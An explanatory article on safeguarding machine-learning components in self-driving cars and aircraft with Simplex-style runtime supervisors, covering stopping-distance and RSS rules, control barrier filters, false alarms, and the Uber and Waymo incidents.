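# Safeguards Around Machine-Learning Components and Their Effect on Cybersecurity Risk

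## What a supervised machine-learning component is and why engineers build one

A supervised machine-learning component is a part of a machine that gets its behaviour from training data and works under a conventional safeguard. The learned component does the difficult job, such as driving a car. The safeguard, or supervisor, is ordinary hardware or software that can limit the component's commands, overrule them or shut the component down. The name is unrelated to "supervised learning", a way of training on labelled examples. Engineers build such pairs when they want a neural network's abilities but cannot prove that it will always act safely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists applications in road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms.

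### From sensor data to brakes and steering

A self-driving car processes sensor data in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) take measurements many times a second. Perception software uses these to identify what is around the car, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, a lorry ahead or a lane marking. Planning software uses that information to choose a path and a speed, and control software converts them into commands for the brakes, steering and motor.

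Learned components are hardest to avoid in perception, because nobody has managed to write rules that pick a pedestrian out of pixel values. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, scientific bodies that advise the US government, describes a typical architecture with eight separate computer-vision components in perception alone. One module merges their outputs, and another uses them to work out the car's position. These modules may also be learned. The designer can use learned software, conventional software or a mixture for planning and control.

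In newer designs, the steps in this chain are less distinct. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes vehicles that use foundation models, which are very large networks trained on broad data. Some of these models take camera images and an instruction as input and output an action. When a single network covers more of the chain, other software has fewer intermediate results to check.

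Errors also pass from one component to the next. If the perception component misses a stopped lorry, the planner will plan a path through it and the controller will follow that path, even if both work perfectly.

### Why a neural network resists verification

Verifying a system means showing that it meets its requirements. With conventional code, an engineer traces the code back to a written specification and can sometimes prove mathematically that the two agree. A neural network has no such specification. For example, nobody has formally defined "there is a car in this image" in terms of pixels. The training examples stand in for the specification, but the National Academies point out that they always leave gaps, since no one can collect every possible combination of camera image and lidar scan. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that similar inputs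 produce suitably similar outputs.

Rare inputs are a second difficulty. Training usually minimises the average error, so a network can do badly on uncommon cases and still reach a low average. It can also do well for the wrong reason. The National Academies describe an image classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. Such a classifier scores well as long as the animals in the test pictures appear against the same backgrounds as in training. A road-sign detector trained on clear-weather photographs has the same weakness in fog.

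An attacker can also change a network's output by altering an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, and researchers have fooled vision systems in the physical world with stickers. On RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such alterations, the best accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70 per cent when the National Academies reported in 2025. Formal methods can prove that a network's output stays the same under narrowly defined changes, such as pixel shifts below a fixed total amount. These proofs do not scale to large networks, and they may well not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal.

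That leaves testing, which would take too long to demonstrate the reliability that safety-critical systems need. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the National Academies' committee, as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent, while safety-critical systems call for error rates around one in a billion. The percentages normally describe a share of test cases, whereas aviation's version of the stricter figure, given by Hobbs and colleagues, is one failure in a billion flight hours, but the gap is real either way. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need more than eleven years to accumulate that many, and retraining the network would put the earlier evidence in doubt.

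### The supervisor and its parts

For example, a learned component is driving a car along a city street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). It may miss an obstacle in the lane, so a supervisor measures the distance to whatever is ahead and can apply the brakes.

The supervisor consists of a monitor and a switch. The monitor uses measurements to determine whether the learned component may stay in control, and the switch selects which commands reach the brakes and steering. In a takeover, the supervisor removes control from the learned component and gives it to the fallback, which is a simpler controller or a fixed manoeuvre. In this car, the fallback is braking to a stop. The supervisor can err by taking over when the learned component is driving safely (a needless takeover) or by failing to take over when the car is heading into danger (a missed takeover).

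The supervisor does not need to know what a pedestrian looks like. Given a sound measurement of speed and distance, it only has to work out whether there is still room to brake. Engineers can write a specification for that because it is a question about physics. They then have to prove that a much smaller component works correctly, instead of the network. Hobbs and colleagues stress that verifying the safeguard gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat the work when the main controller changes. A manufacturer could retrain the driving network every month and keep the same proof.

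The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no fallback can save. For the car at 15 m/s, the monitor therefore has to compare the distance the car needs to stop with the distance it has left.

They also advise against adding a supervisor if a simple controller can do the whole job or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively, because the supervisor would add cost, complexity and more parts that can fail. A supervisor also doesn't excuse a poor main controller, since it supplements engineers' confidence in that controller rather than replacing it.

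### From Simplex to runtime assurance

The design, called the Simplex architecture, originally addressed a different problem, software upgrades. Plant operators wanted to replace control software without stopping the plant, but a new version might contain bugs. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one and adds logic that switches between them. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues demonstrated it on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. A related article, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998), says the technology was developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

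Lui Sha, one of the four people behind the 1998 work, turned it into a general argument in 2001, in an article called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides about the article under the same title, sets out the reasoning. It starts from a simple model of reliability:

R = e^(−kCt/E)

Here R is the probability that a program runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent developing it, and k is a constant. The model can be used to compare a single version with an older remedy, in which three teams each write a version and the majority decides. If total effort is fixed, each team gets a third of it. With kCt set to 1 and E to 10, a single version developed with all the effort has a reliability of 0.90, while the three versions have a reliability of 0.74 each and 0.83 by majority vote. Voting overtakes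 the single version once E passes about 22, but only if the versions fail independently, and Foo notes that no method can assure this. Reducing complexity improves reliability more surely. A program a tenth as complex reaches 0.99 with the original effort.

So the money should go first into a small core that guarantees the critical function, with the ambitious software running on top. Foo's slides list neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that belong in the ambitious software.

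*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with list sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. When it finishes, a quick check tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and usually arrives quickly.

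Unlike a sorted list, a steering command often can't be checked for correctness. Sha therefore proposes checking only whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the system accepts the command. Sha finds the same pattern in the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and sophisticated and whose secondary controller is based on control laws that had been used on the 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary controller can handle.

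*Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) applied the design to industrial embedded systems. Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for keeping an unverified component safe by supervising it while it runs. The term also covers safeguards that change a command only as much as safety requires instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues judged in 2022 that runtime assurance was becoming the dominant way to enforce safety in real-world autonomous systems, and by then the standards body ASTM had published a standard for its use in unmanned aircraft. The design's basic parts have changed very little since 1998. The scheme that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2026 for vehicles with foundation models has a Simplex architecture as its bottom layer, with a learned controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller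 and a mechanism that switches between the two controllers.

### A rescue over Arizona

The clearest demonstration comes from a fighter aircraft, with a human pilot in place of the learned component. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, installed on the jets since late 2014, then took over, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

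As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the rescue manoeuvre began now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path reaches the buffer, the system performs the manoeuvre, which is always the same roll and pull. A fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify in advance, and pilots found it familiar.

The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Avoiding interference ranked above preventing collisions because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots turn it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead them to do so. To find out what counts as interference, a 1995 study had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that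 a takeover is not a nuisance if it comes within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

### Safety and security

In this context, engineers use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and faults, and "security" to mean protection against an adversary. The same machinery may provide both, but the reasoning that justifies it is different for each.

Safety engineers reason with probabilities. Suppose the learned driver misses one obstacle in a thousand and the monitor also misses one in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. An attacker, however, deliberately looks for an object that both overlook, and for that object the chance of a double miss is close to one. The same applies to any combination of circumstances that a designer has dismissed as too unlikely to matter, if an attacker can arrange it.

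Sha notes that the guarantees hold under a given fault model, a stated list of what may go wrong. Engineers must then show that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs in time, and that it works despite every fault on the list. The list can be too short even without an adversary. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change how a system moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer suits it. For example, a car has this problem if its fallback assumes healthy brakes and the brakes are worn.

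The design allows the learned component to fail in any way. The sorting example works for any fast program, including a malicious one. Likewise, a supervisor that blocks every command leaving too little room to brake will do so whether the command came from a software bug, a sticker on a sign or an intruder's code. This is the security benefit of the design. It allows much less to go wrong with the supervisor, and rests on three assumptions: the distance measurement is roughly right, the supervisor's software is intact, and the brakes respond. An attacker may need to break only one of them. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly list a larger attack surface, meaning more points at which an attacker can influence the system, among the drawbacks of adding a supervisor.

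A sensible safety rule can also help an attacker. The F-16 system must not start a rescue while a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might make it steer the aircraft into the ground. This rule is prudent against random faults, but an attacker able to fake a failure report could use it to block a rescue. In the car at 15 m/s, an attacker could try to make the supervisor brake hard for no reason with traffic close behind, or keep it from braking when the learned driver has missed something in the road.

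## Writing the rule for when the supervisor takes over

Engineers build the takeover rule from two sets of states. A state here means the few numbers that matter for safety, which for a car approaching an obstacle are its speed and its distance from the obstacle. The safe set contains every state that violates no safety requirement. If the only requirement is to avoid hitting the obstacle, any state with some distance left is in the safe set, whatever the speed. The smaller recoverable set contains only the states from which the fallback can still keep the car in the safe set. Some authors use different names. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the constraint set and the smaller one the safe set.

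For a car heading straight for a wall, the boundary of the recoverable set is the highest speed from which the car can still stop in time. A car that brakes at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v, so at distance d that highest speed is √(2bd). With brakes that manage 6 m/s², a car 12 metres from the wall can just stop from 12 m/s. At 13 m/s it is still in the safe set because it hasn't hit the wall, but it is outside the recoverable set because it can't stop in time.

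The recoverable set depends on the fallback. A fallback that can also steer around the wall has a larger recoverable set than one that can only brake, so the learned component can stay in charge for longer. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) search for the backup controller that can recover from the largest possible region, and they also impose a deadline for the recovery.

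### The switching formula

Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, give the Simplex rule in a form that a program can apply at every control step:

u = u_L if x′ is in R

u = u_F otherwise

Here u is the command that reaches the brakes and steering, u_L is the learned component's command, and u_F is the fallback's. R is the recoverable set, and x′ is the state the monitor predicts for the next step if the car carries out u_L.

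The monitor has to compare x′ with the recoverable set, because a check against the safe set would give a warning too late. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) gives inertia as the reason. Suppose a monitor runs ten times a second and checks only whether the next state is a collision. At 15 m/s the car covers 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor would leave the learned component in charge until the obstacle was less than 1.5 metres away. Even with the fallback in control, the car would then hit the obstacle at almost full speed.

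With R in the formula, safety follows by induction. The car starts in a recoverable state. At each step, either the learned component's command leads to another recoverable state, or the fallback acts from a state where, by definition, it can still succeed.

### The last moment for the car at 15 m/s

The fallback for the car on the city street is to brake to a stop at 6 m/s². Before the car slows, the sensors must measure, the monitor must compute and the brakes must build up force. If this takes 0.5 seconds, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before it starts to slow. Braking takes another 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres. The stopping distance is therefore 26.25 metres, and a state at 15 m/s is recoverable only if the obstacle is at least that far away.

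A slightly late takeover fails badly. If the supervisor acts only about 0.4 seconds late, with 20 metres left, the car travels 7.5 of those metres before it starts braking and hits the obstacle at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h).

Since the monitor in the formula predicts one step ahead, it has to act a little before the remaining distance falls to 26.25 metres. With ten checks a second and a learned component that holds the car's speed, the monitor must take over at the first check with less than 27.75 metres left, because the next 1.5 metres would carry the car past the boundary. If the learned component commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² instead, the limit rises to about 28.4 metres, because the car would cover slightly more ground before the next check and need slightly more room to stop after it.

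These figures depend on how the car is modelled. On a wet road where braking is limited to 3 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 26.25 to 45 metres. At 30 m/s on a dry road it is 90 metres. Engineers must therefore either assume the worst road the car will meet, so that the supervisor takes over early on all other roads, or let the supervisor measure the road's grip, which makes it depend on one more input. The calculation also assumes accurate measurements, and an attacker who falsifies the distance can defeat it however carefully engineers chose the margin.

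Hobbs and colleagues call a formula like this one an explicit rule. Engineers work out the recoverable set in advance, and the monitor looks up whether the car is in it. For complicated machines, engineers may be unable to derive such a formula, or the derivation may yield a set much smaller than the true one. The alternative is an implicit rule, in which the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted state and checks that the simulated car stays safe until it stops. Simulating a few seconds is enough, because a stationary car stays where it is. However, the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it reaches, and the simulation tests only sampled moments, so a violation could in principle fall between two of them.

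Mehmood and colleagues extend the implicit approach so that it no longer needs a verified fallback. At every step, an unverified controller proposes a complete escape plan that starts with the learned component's next command. The monitor simulates the plan and accepts the command only if the plan keeps the system safe indefinitely. If the check fails or runs out of time, the system carries out the last plan that passed. They tested this in a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle under the control of neural networks. Two aircraft collided when the monitor was off, but all of them crossed while keeping 1,500 feet apart when it was on. The method needs more computation at runtime, and its guarantee still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

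### Mobileye's distance formula

The stopping distance of 26.25 metres suits a stationary obstacle. Applied to the car ahead in moving traffic, it would produce constant takeovers, since few drivers in a city leave that much room. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a rule that takes the other car's motion into account. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The minimum distance to a vehicle ahead that is travelling in the same direction is

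d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. In the formula v is the speed of the car behind, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, and b the braking it is sure to achieve afterwards. The last term is the distance the front vehicle needs to stop from its speed v_f if it brakes as hard as it might, at b_f.

The formula is more cautious than the simple calculation in that it allows for the car speeding up until the response begins, which is sensible when the component in charge may be faulty. With ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 7.5 + 0.25 metres during the delay and reaches 16 m/s. It then needs 16²/12 = 21.33 metres to stop. For a stationary obstacle the last term is zero, so the total is about 29.1 metres, or 2.8 metres more than before.

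If the obstacle is instead a car that is also travelling at 15 m/s and could brake at 8 m/s², the last term subtracts about 14.1 metres, and the minimum falls to 15 metres. That is a one-second gap, much closer to how people drive. The reduction assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_f. If it stops more abruptly, perhaps because it has hit something, the guarantee no longer holds.

RSS has a similar formula for the sideways gap between vehicles, and it calls for a response only when both gaps are too small. It also has rules for right of way and for places with poor visibility. The "responsibility" in the name is literal, since RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident through its own fault, though the car may still be in one that somebody else causes. This matters when RSS is used as a takeover rule, because an attacker may not behave as the rule assumes reasonable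 road users will.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Under Simplex, control passes from the learned component to the fallback all at once. A filter instead makes the smallest change to the learned component's command that keeps the car recoverable. Ravaioli and colleagues implement both. Their filter uses a control barrier function, which is a function h of the state that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its boundary. For the example car, a suitable h is the spare distance:

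h = d − (0.5v + v²/12)

The filter accepts a command only if

(rate of change of h) + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. (Their general version replaces αh with any function that is zero at h = 0 and rises with h.) At the boundary, h must not fall at all. Further inside, it may fall, but more and more slowly as the spare distance runs out.

With α set to 1 per second, the condition limits the acceleration of a car at 15 m/s to (h − 15)/3 m/s². With 41.25 metres left, h is 15 and the limit is zero, so the car may hold its speed but not increase it. At 33.75 metres the filter insists on braking at 2.5 m/s², and at 26.25 metres on 5 m/s². The Simplex supervisor would have done nothing until about 28 metres and would then have braked at 6 m/s². Passengers would probably prefer the filter. (The sum treats the half-second delay as a reserve of distance. A real design would have to model the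 delay itself.)

For one command and one constraint, the filter takes the lower of the requested acceleration and the limit. With both steering and braking, and several constraints, it solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the requested one. If an engineer used the bare distance d as h, its rate of change would be −v, which the brakes can't alter instantly, so the condition would contain no command to correct. A higher-order barrier function solves this by also constraining how the rate of change itself may develop.

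Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compare the approaches for small on-board computers and favour Simplex. They object that a filter's optimisation must finish within every control period, which is hard to guarantee when the machine responds to commands in a complicated way, and that it may have no solution. A filter that looks only at the present moment can lead the system to a state where two constraints conflict, and if the solver fails there, the guarantee no longer holds. In their own Simplex design for a delivery robot, the switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

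They also consider blending, in which the system mixes the commands of the two controllers and gives the fallback more weight as danger approaches. Blending is smooth, but mixing two good commands can produce a bad one. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average command steers straight into it.

The choice between a filter and a Simplex supervisor also affects security. Under a filter, an intruder who has replaced the learned component's code keeps control of the car and can hold it at the edge of the recoverable set indefinitely. The filter's guarantee covers this if its model and measurements are good, but the car has no margin for an error in either. A Simplex supervisor can remove the compromised component from control altogether.

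### Switching back and forth

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, in which the fallback stays in control after a takeover until some release condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the state is acceptable again. An unlatched supervisor can switch many times in quick succession.

Suppose that the example car's brakes act at once and that the learned component, which has missed the obstacle, keeps the car's speed constant whenever it has control. The supervisor brakes at the boundary. After about three checks, the car has slowed enough for the next state to count as recoverable, so the switch gives control back. One check later, the car is at the boundary again. The brakes would grab and release two or three times a second. Filters have a related problem called chattering, in which small fluctuations in the measurements turn a constraint on and off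 close to the boundary. Jäger and colleagues list jerky commands and worn actuators among the results. Switching can even make a system unstable when each controller would be stable by itself.

The usual way to prevent rapid switching between controllers is a minimum dwell time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, add a second condition to the switching formula, so the learned controller may drive only if the predicted state is acceptable and at least T_d seconds have passed since the fallback took over. They applied it to a delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its planned path along a pavement two metres wide. The wait delays only the return to the learned controller, not a takeover, so it reduces performance without weakening the safety argument.

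For a self-driving car, a latch that holds until the car has stopped is even simpler. However, a single false alarm, whether accidental or deliberate, would then stop the car completely, while an unlatched supervisor would only brake briefly.

### The price of false alarms

A supervisor that rejected every command from the learned component would be safe by the definitions above. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which states that the learned component keeps control throughout if all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real systems fall short of the last two conditions. If engineers underestimate the recoverable set, the supervisor takes over earlier than it needs to, and the better-performing learned component is in control for less time.

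Measurement errors also cause needless takeovers, and more frequent checks cause more of them. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one check out of a million. A million checks take 100,000 seconds, so the car makes a needless stop about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet with 1,000 cars on the road would have a needless stop about every 100 seconds, and each one may cause a rear-end collision.

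The obvious remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If the supervisor waits for three, the third comes 0.2 seconds after the first. A car at 15 m/s travels another 3 metres in that time, so its stopping distance rises from 26.25 to 29.25 metres. Engineers who add this wait need to compensate by setting the threshold so that the alarm triggers earlier, or by lowering the car's speed. A car at 14 m/s with the extra delay needs about as much room to stop as one at 15 m/s without it.

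False alarms tend to come in runs, because the steam or reflection that caused the first one is still there a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has an even chance of repeating at the next check, requiring three alarms in a row reduces needless stops from one every 28 hours to one every 111. If the errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in three billion years. The rule offers little protection against deliberately falsified measurements, because attackers can make them persist for as long as they want.

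Waiting for confirmation can also delay the takeover in a real emergency, because the count goes back to zero if the sensors lose the obstacle for a single check.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

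The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. It placed her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, and recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact.

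Even then it did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had been worried about false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, before any emergency braking. During the pause the system was supposed to confirm the hazard or find another path, or the operator might take over. It was a confirmation rule like the three alarms in a row, but it lasted five times as long, and at that speed the car travelled about 19 metres in the meantime. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without trying to reduce the force of the impact. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator had been looking at a phone, which the NTSB named in its finding of probable cause, along with failings in Uber's safety management.

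Even without the pause, the car would have hit Herzberg. She was about 22 metres away when the system recognised the emergency, and a car at 43 mph needs about 26 metres to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest braking the system allowed. The car had already left the recoverable set. Immediate full braking could at best have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, which might have saved her life. A separate supervisor would have done no better if it measured only the distance to objects already in the lane. To stop in time, it would have had to act while Herzberg was still beside the car's path, which would have required a rule about sideways movement and a steady record of where she had been.

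The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was a separate system with the authority to brake, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brake module could not prioritize commands if both systems sent them, so the car lacked a proper switch. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system active, the car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was simulating its own product, but the margin is large. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause and changed its cars so that the factory braking could stay on.

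### Closed lanes and other things a distance rule leaves out

Distance rules deal with collisions, but a car can enter a prohibited area without being about to hit anything. During 2026, robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives Waymo's account of the first series of incidents. In April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the driving system had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

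Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software. The new version recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June; *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the gradual return of rides to late July.

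The problem continued after the changes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one, on 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department noted that the new incidents had followed the corrective actions taken after May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

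On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls of 4,488 vehicles each, Claims Journal reported in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal fault before it filed the recall, Rivers writes, but by the end of November its only remedy for the closed-lane fault was to keep the cars off freeways.

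Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents in the autumn involved no collisions or injuries. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. Sataua quotes the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who cautions that the software has kept changing over those miles. Even if the figure is accurate, it is compatible with the regulator's description of the freeway driving as an "imminent hazard", because Waymo was counting crashes and the regulator was looking at cars in places where people were working on the road.

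The filings describe the driving system as a whole, so they are not evidence about any internal safeguard. But they show hazards a designer would miss by relying on distance alone. An empty lane behind a row of cones has hundreds of metres of clear road, so it satisfies both the stopping-distance formula and RSS. A filter with only distance constraints could even steer a car into such a lane to avoid a slow lorry. Floods pose a similar problem, because a monitor that measures only the distance to solid objects can register deep water as flat, open road. In May Waymo had recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

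Engineers can add "the car is not in a closed lane" to the definition of the safe set in a single line, but the condition is hard to measure. Recognizing cones, temporary signs and a police officer's raised hand requires a system that can interpret images. If the supervisor uses a neural network for this, it is no longer the small, provable program that justified the design. A database of planned closures avoids the network, but it omits unplanned closures, and the data feed gives an attacker another way in.

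A rule that keeps the car off freeways altogether is much easier to enforce, because a supervisor needs only a map and a trustworthy position reading to check it. But it also prevents freeway trips the car could have made safely, and it doesn't address closed lanes on city streets.

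## Choosing what the supervisor watches and how independent it must be

The designer has to decide where a takeover rule gets its measurements. When the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the supervisor brakes if an obstacle is 26.25 metres away. If the supervisor gets that distance from the learned perception component, and the component has missed the obstacle, it treats the road as empty. It leaves the learned component in control until the car crashes, even though the rule is correct.

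### Three kinds of monitor

A state monitor checks the car's physical state, as the stopping-distance rule and RSS do. It can guarantee that the car stays in the recoverable set whatever the learned component commands, but the guarantee does not hold if an object is missing from the measurements.

*SafetyNet* (2021) describes a self-driving car with this kind of protection. A rule-based layer checks every trajectory that a learned planner proposes, and substitutes a fallback if the trajectory leaves the road, comes too close to other road users or requires impossible steering. In simulation the layer cut collisions by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent, but increased passive driving by 29.5 per cent. The layer compares each trajectory with the predicted positions of other road users, so it is much better at catching bad plans than at protecting a pedestrian whose position was not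 predicted.

A cross-checking monitor compares the learned component's output with that of a separate sensor or algorithm. For example, the network may report an empty lane while lidar points form a solid shape 30 metres ahead. If engineers can prove that the second source detects every object above a certain size within a certain range, the monitor will notice every such object that the network misses. If the second source is only usually right, the monitor lowers the probability of a miss by an amount that depends on how independent the two sources are.

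An uncertainty monitor judges whether the input is unfamiliar or the network unsure. One method is to train several networks for the same task and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This can work well before the car gets close to anything, for instance when fog makes the camera images unlike the training images. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synergistic Simplex* that such methods can flag outputs that may be unreliable but give no deterministic guarantee. A network can also be wrong with high confidence. The classifier that recognised bears by the snow behind them might well have labelled a dog in the snow as a bear with high confidence. An attacker who can search for images that fool the network can also search for ones that keep the warning signal low. An uncertainty monitor is therefore more useful for slowing the car early than as its only protection.

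### A lidar detector with a provable bound

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a cross-checking monitor around a detector simple enough to analyse mathematically. They began with four fatal crashes with published investigation reports, including Uber's in Tempe. In each one, the automated system failed to detect something in the car's path or stopped taking it into account. They therefore limited the monitor to checking whether an obstacle is present.

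This makes the task much easier, because the car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it as a lorry or a cow. The object's height matters only if the car might fit underneath. Only errors that make the object seem further away than it is need a strict limit, because they can cause a crash, whereas errors that make it seem closer cause needless braking.

The detector is an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so each direction produces a column of measured points. The algorithm goes up the column from the lowest point, which it assumes to be on the road, and calculates the slope between each point and the next. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and 90 degrees on the back of a lorry. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

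If at least two beams hit an upright obstacle, it is always detected. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle has a slope of s degrees, and the next line, which runs up the obstacle, has a slope of 90 degrees. The slope therefore changes by s and then by 90 − s. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one of them must be 45 degrees or more, which is far above the threshold.

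If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on s alone. The beams spread apart with distance, so an obstacle has to be taller to be sure of catching two of them further away. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a straight line:

y ≥ ax + b

The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle if its height and distance satisfy an inequality whose parameters depend on the lidar and how it is mounted. The analysis also covers sloping obstacles, sloping roads, measurement noise, and objects with a gap underneath, such as a trailer. With sensor values from a published Waymo dataset, the required height stays below half a metre out to the sensor's full range of 75 metres. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, and the required width at that range is less than 20 centimetres.

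Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a neural network, but this one holds only under certain conditions. Every beam that hits something solid must return a signal, which smoke, fog, rain and extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent. The analysis explicitly excludes lidar spoofing, in which an attacker feeds the sensor false returns, and covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. The full algorithm then filters noise and groups points. Those later steps could discard a real obstacle, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

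### The speed limit that follows from the bound

If the detector is certain to find an obstacle only within a certain distance, the car must be able to stop within that distance. Let D be the guaranteed detection range minus a safety margin, L the delay before braking starts, and a the deceleration the car can rely on. (This a is unrelated to the one in the height formula.) The stopping distance is vL + v²/(2a). Setting it equal to D and solving for the speed gives

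v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For the example car, with a = 6 m/s², L = 0.5 s and D = 26.25 m, this gives √(9 + 315) − 3 = 15 m/s, the speed originally used to calculate the stopping distance. A designer can use the formula to work out how fast the car may go, given the sensor's range.

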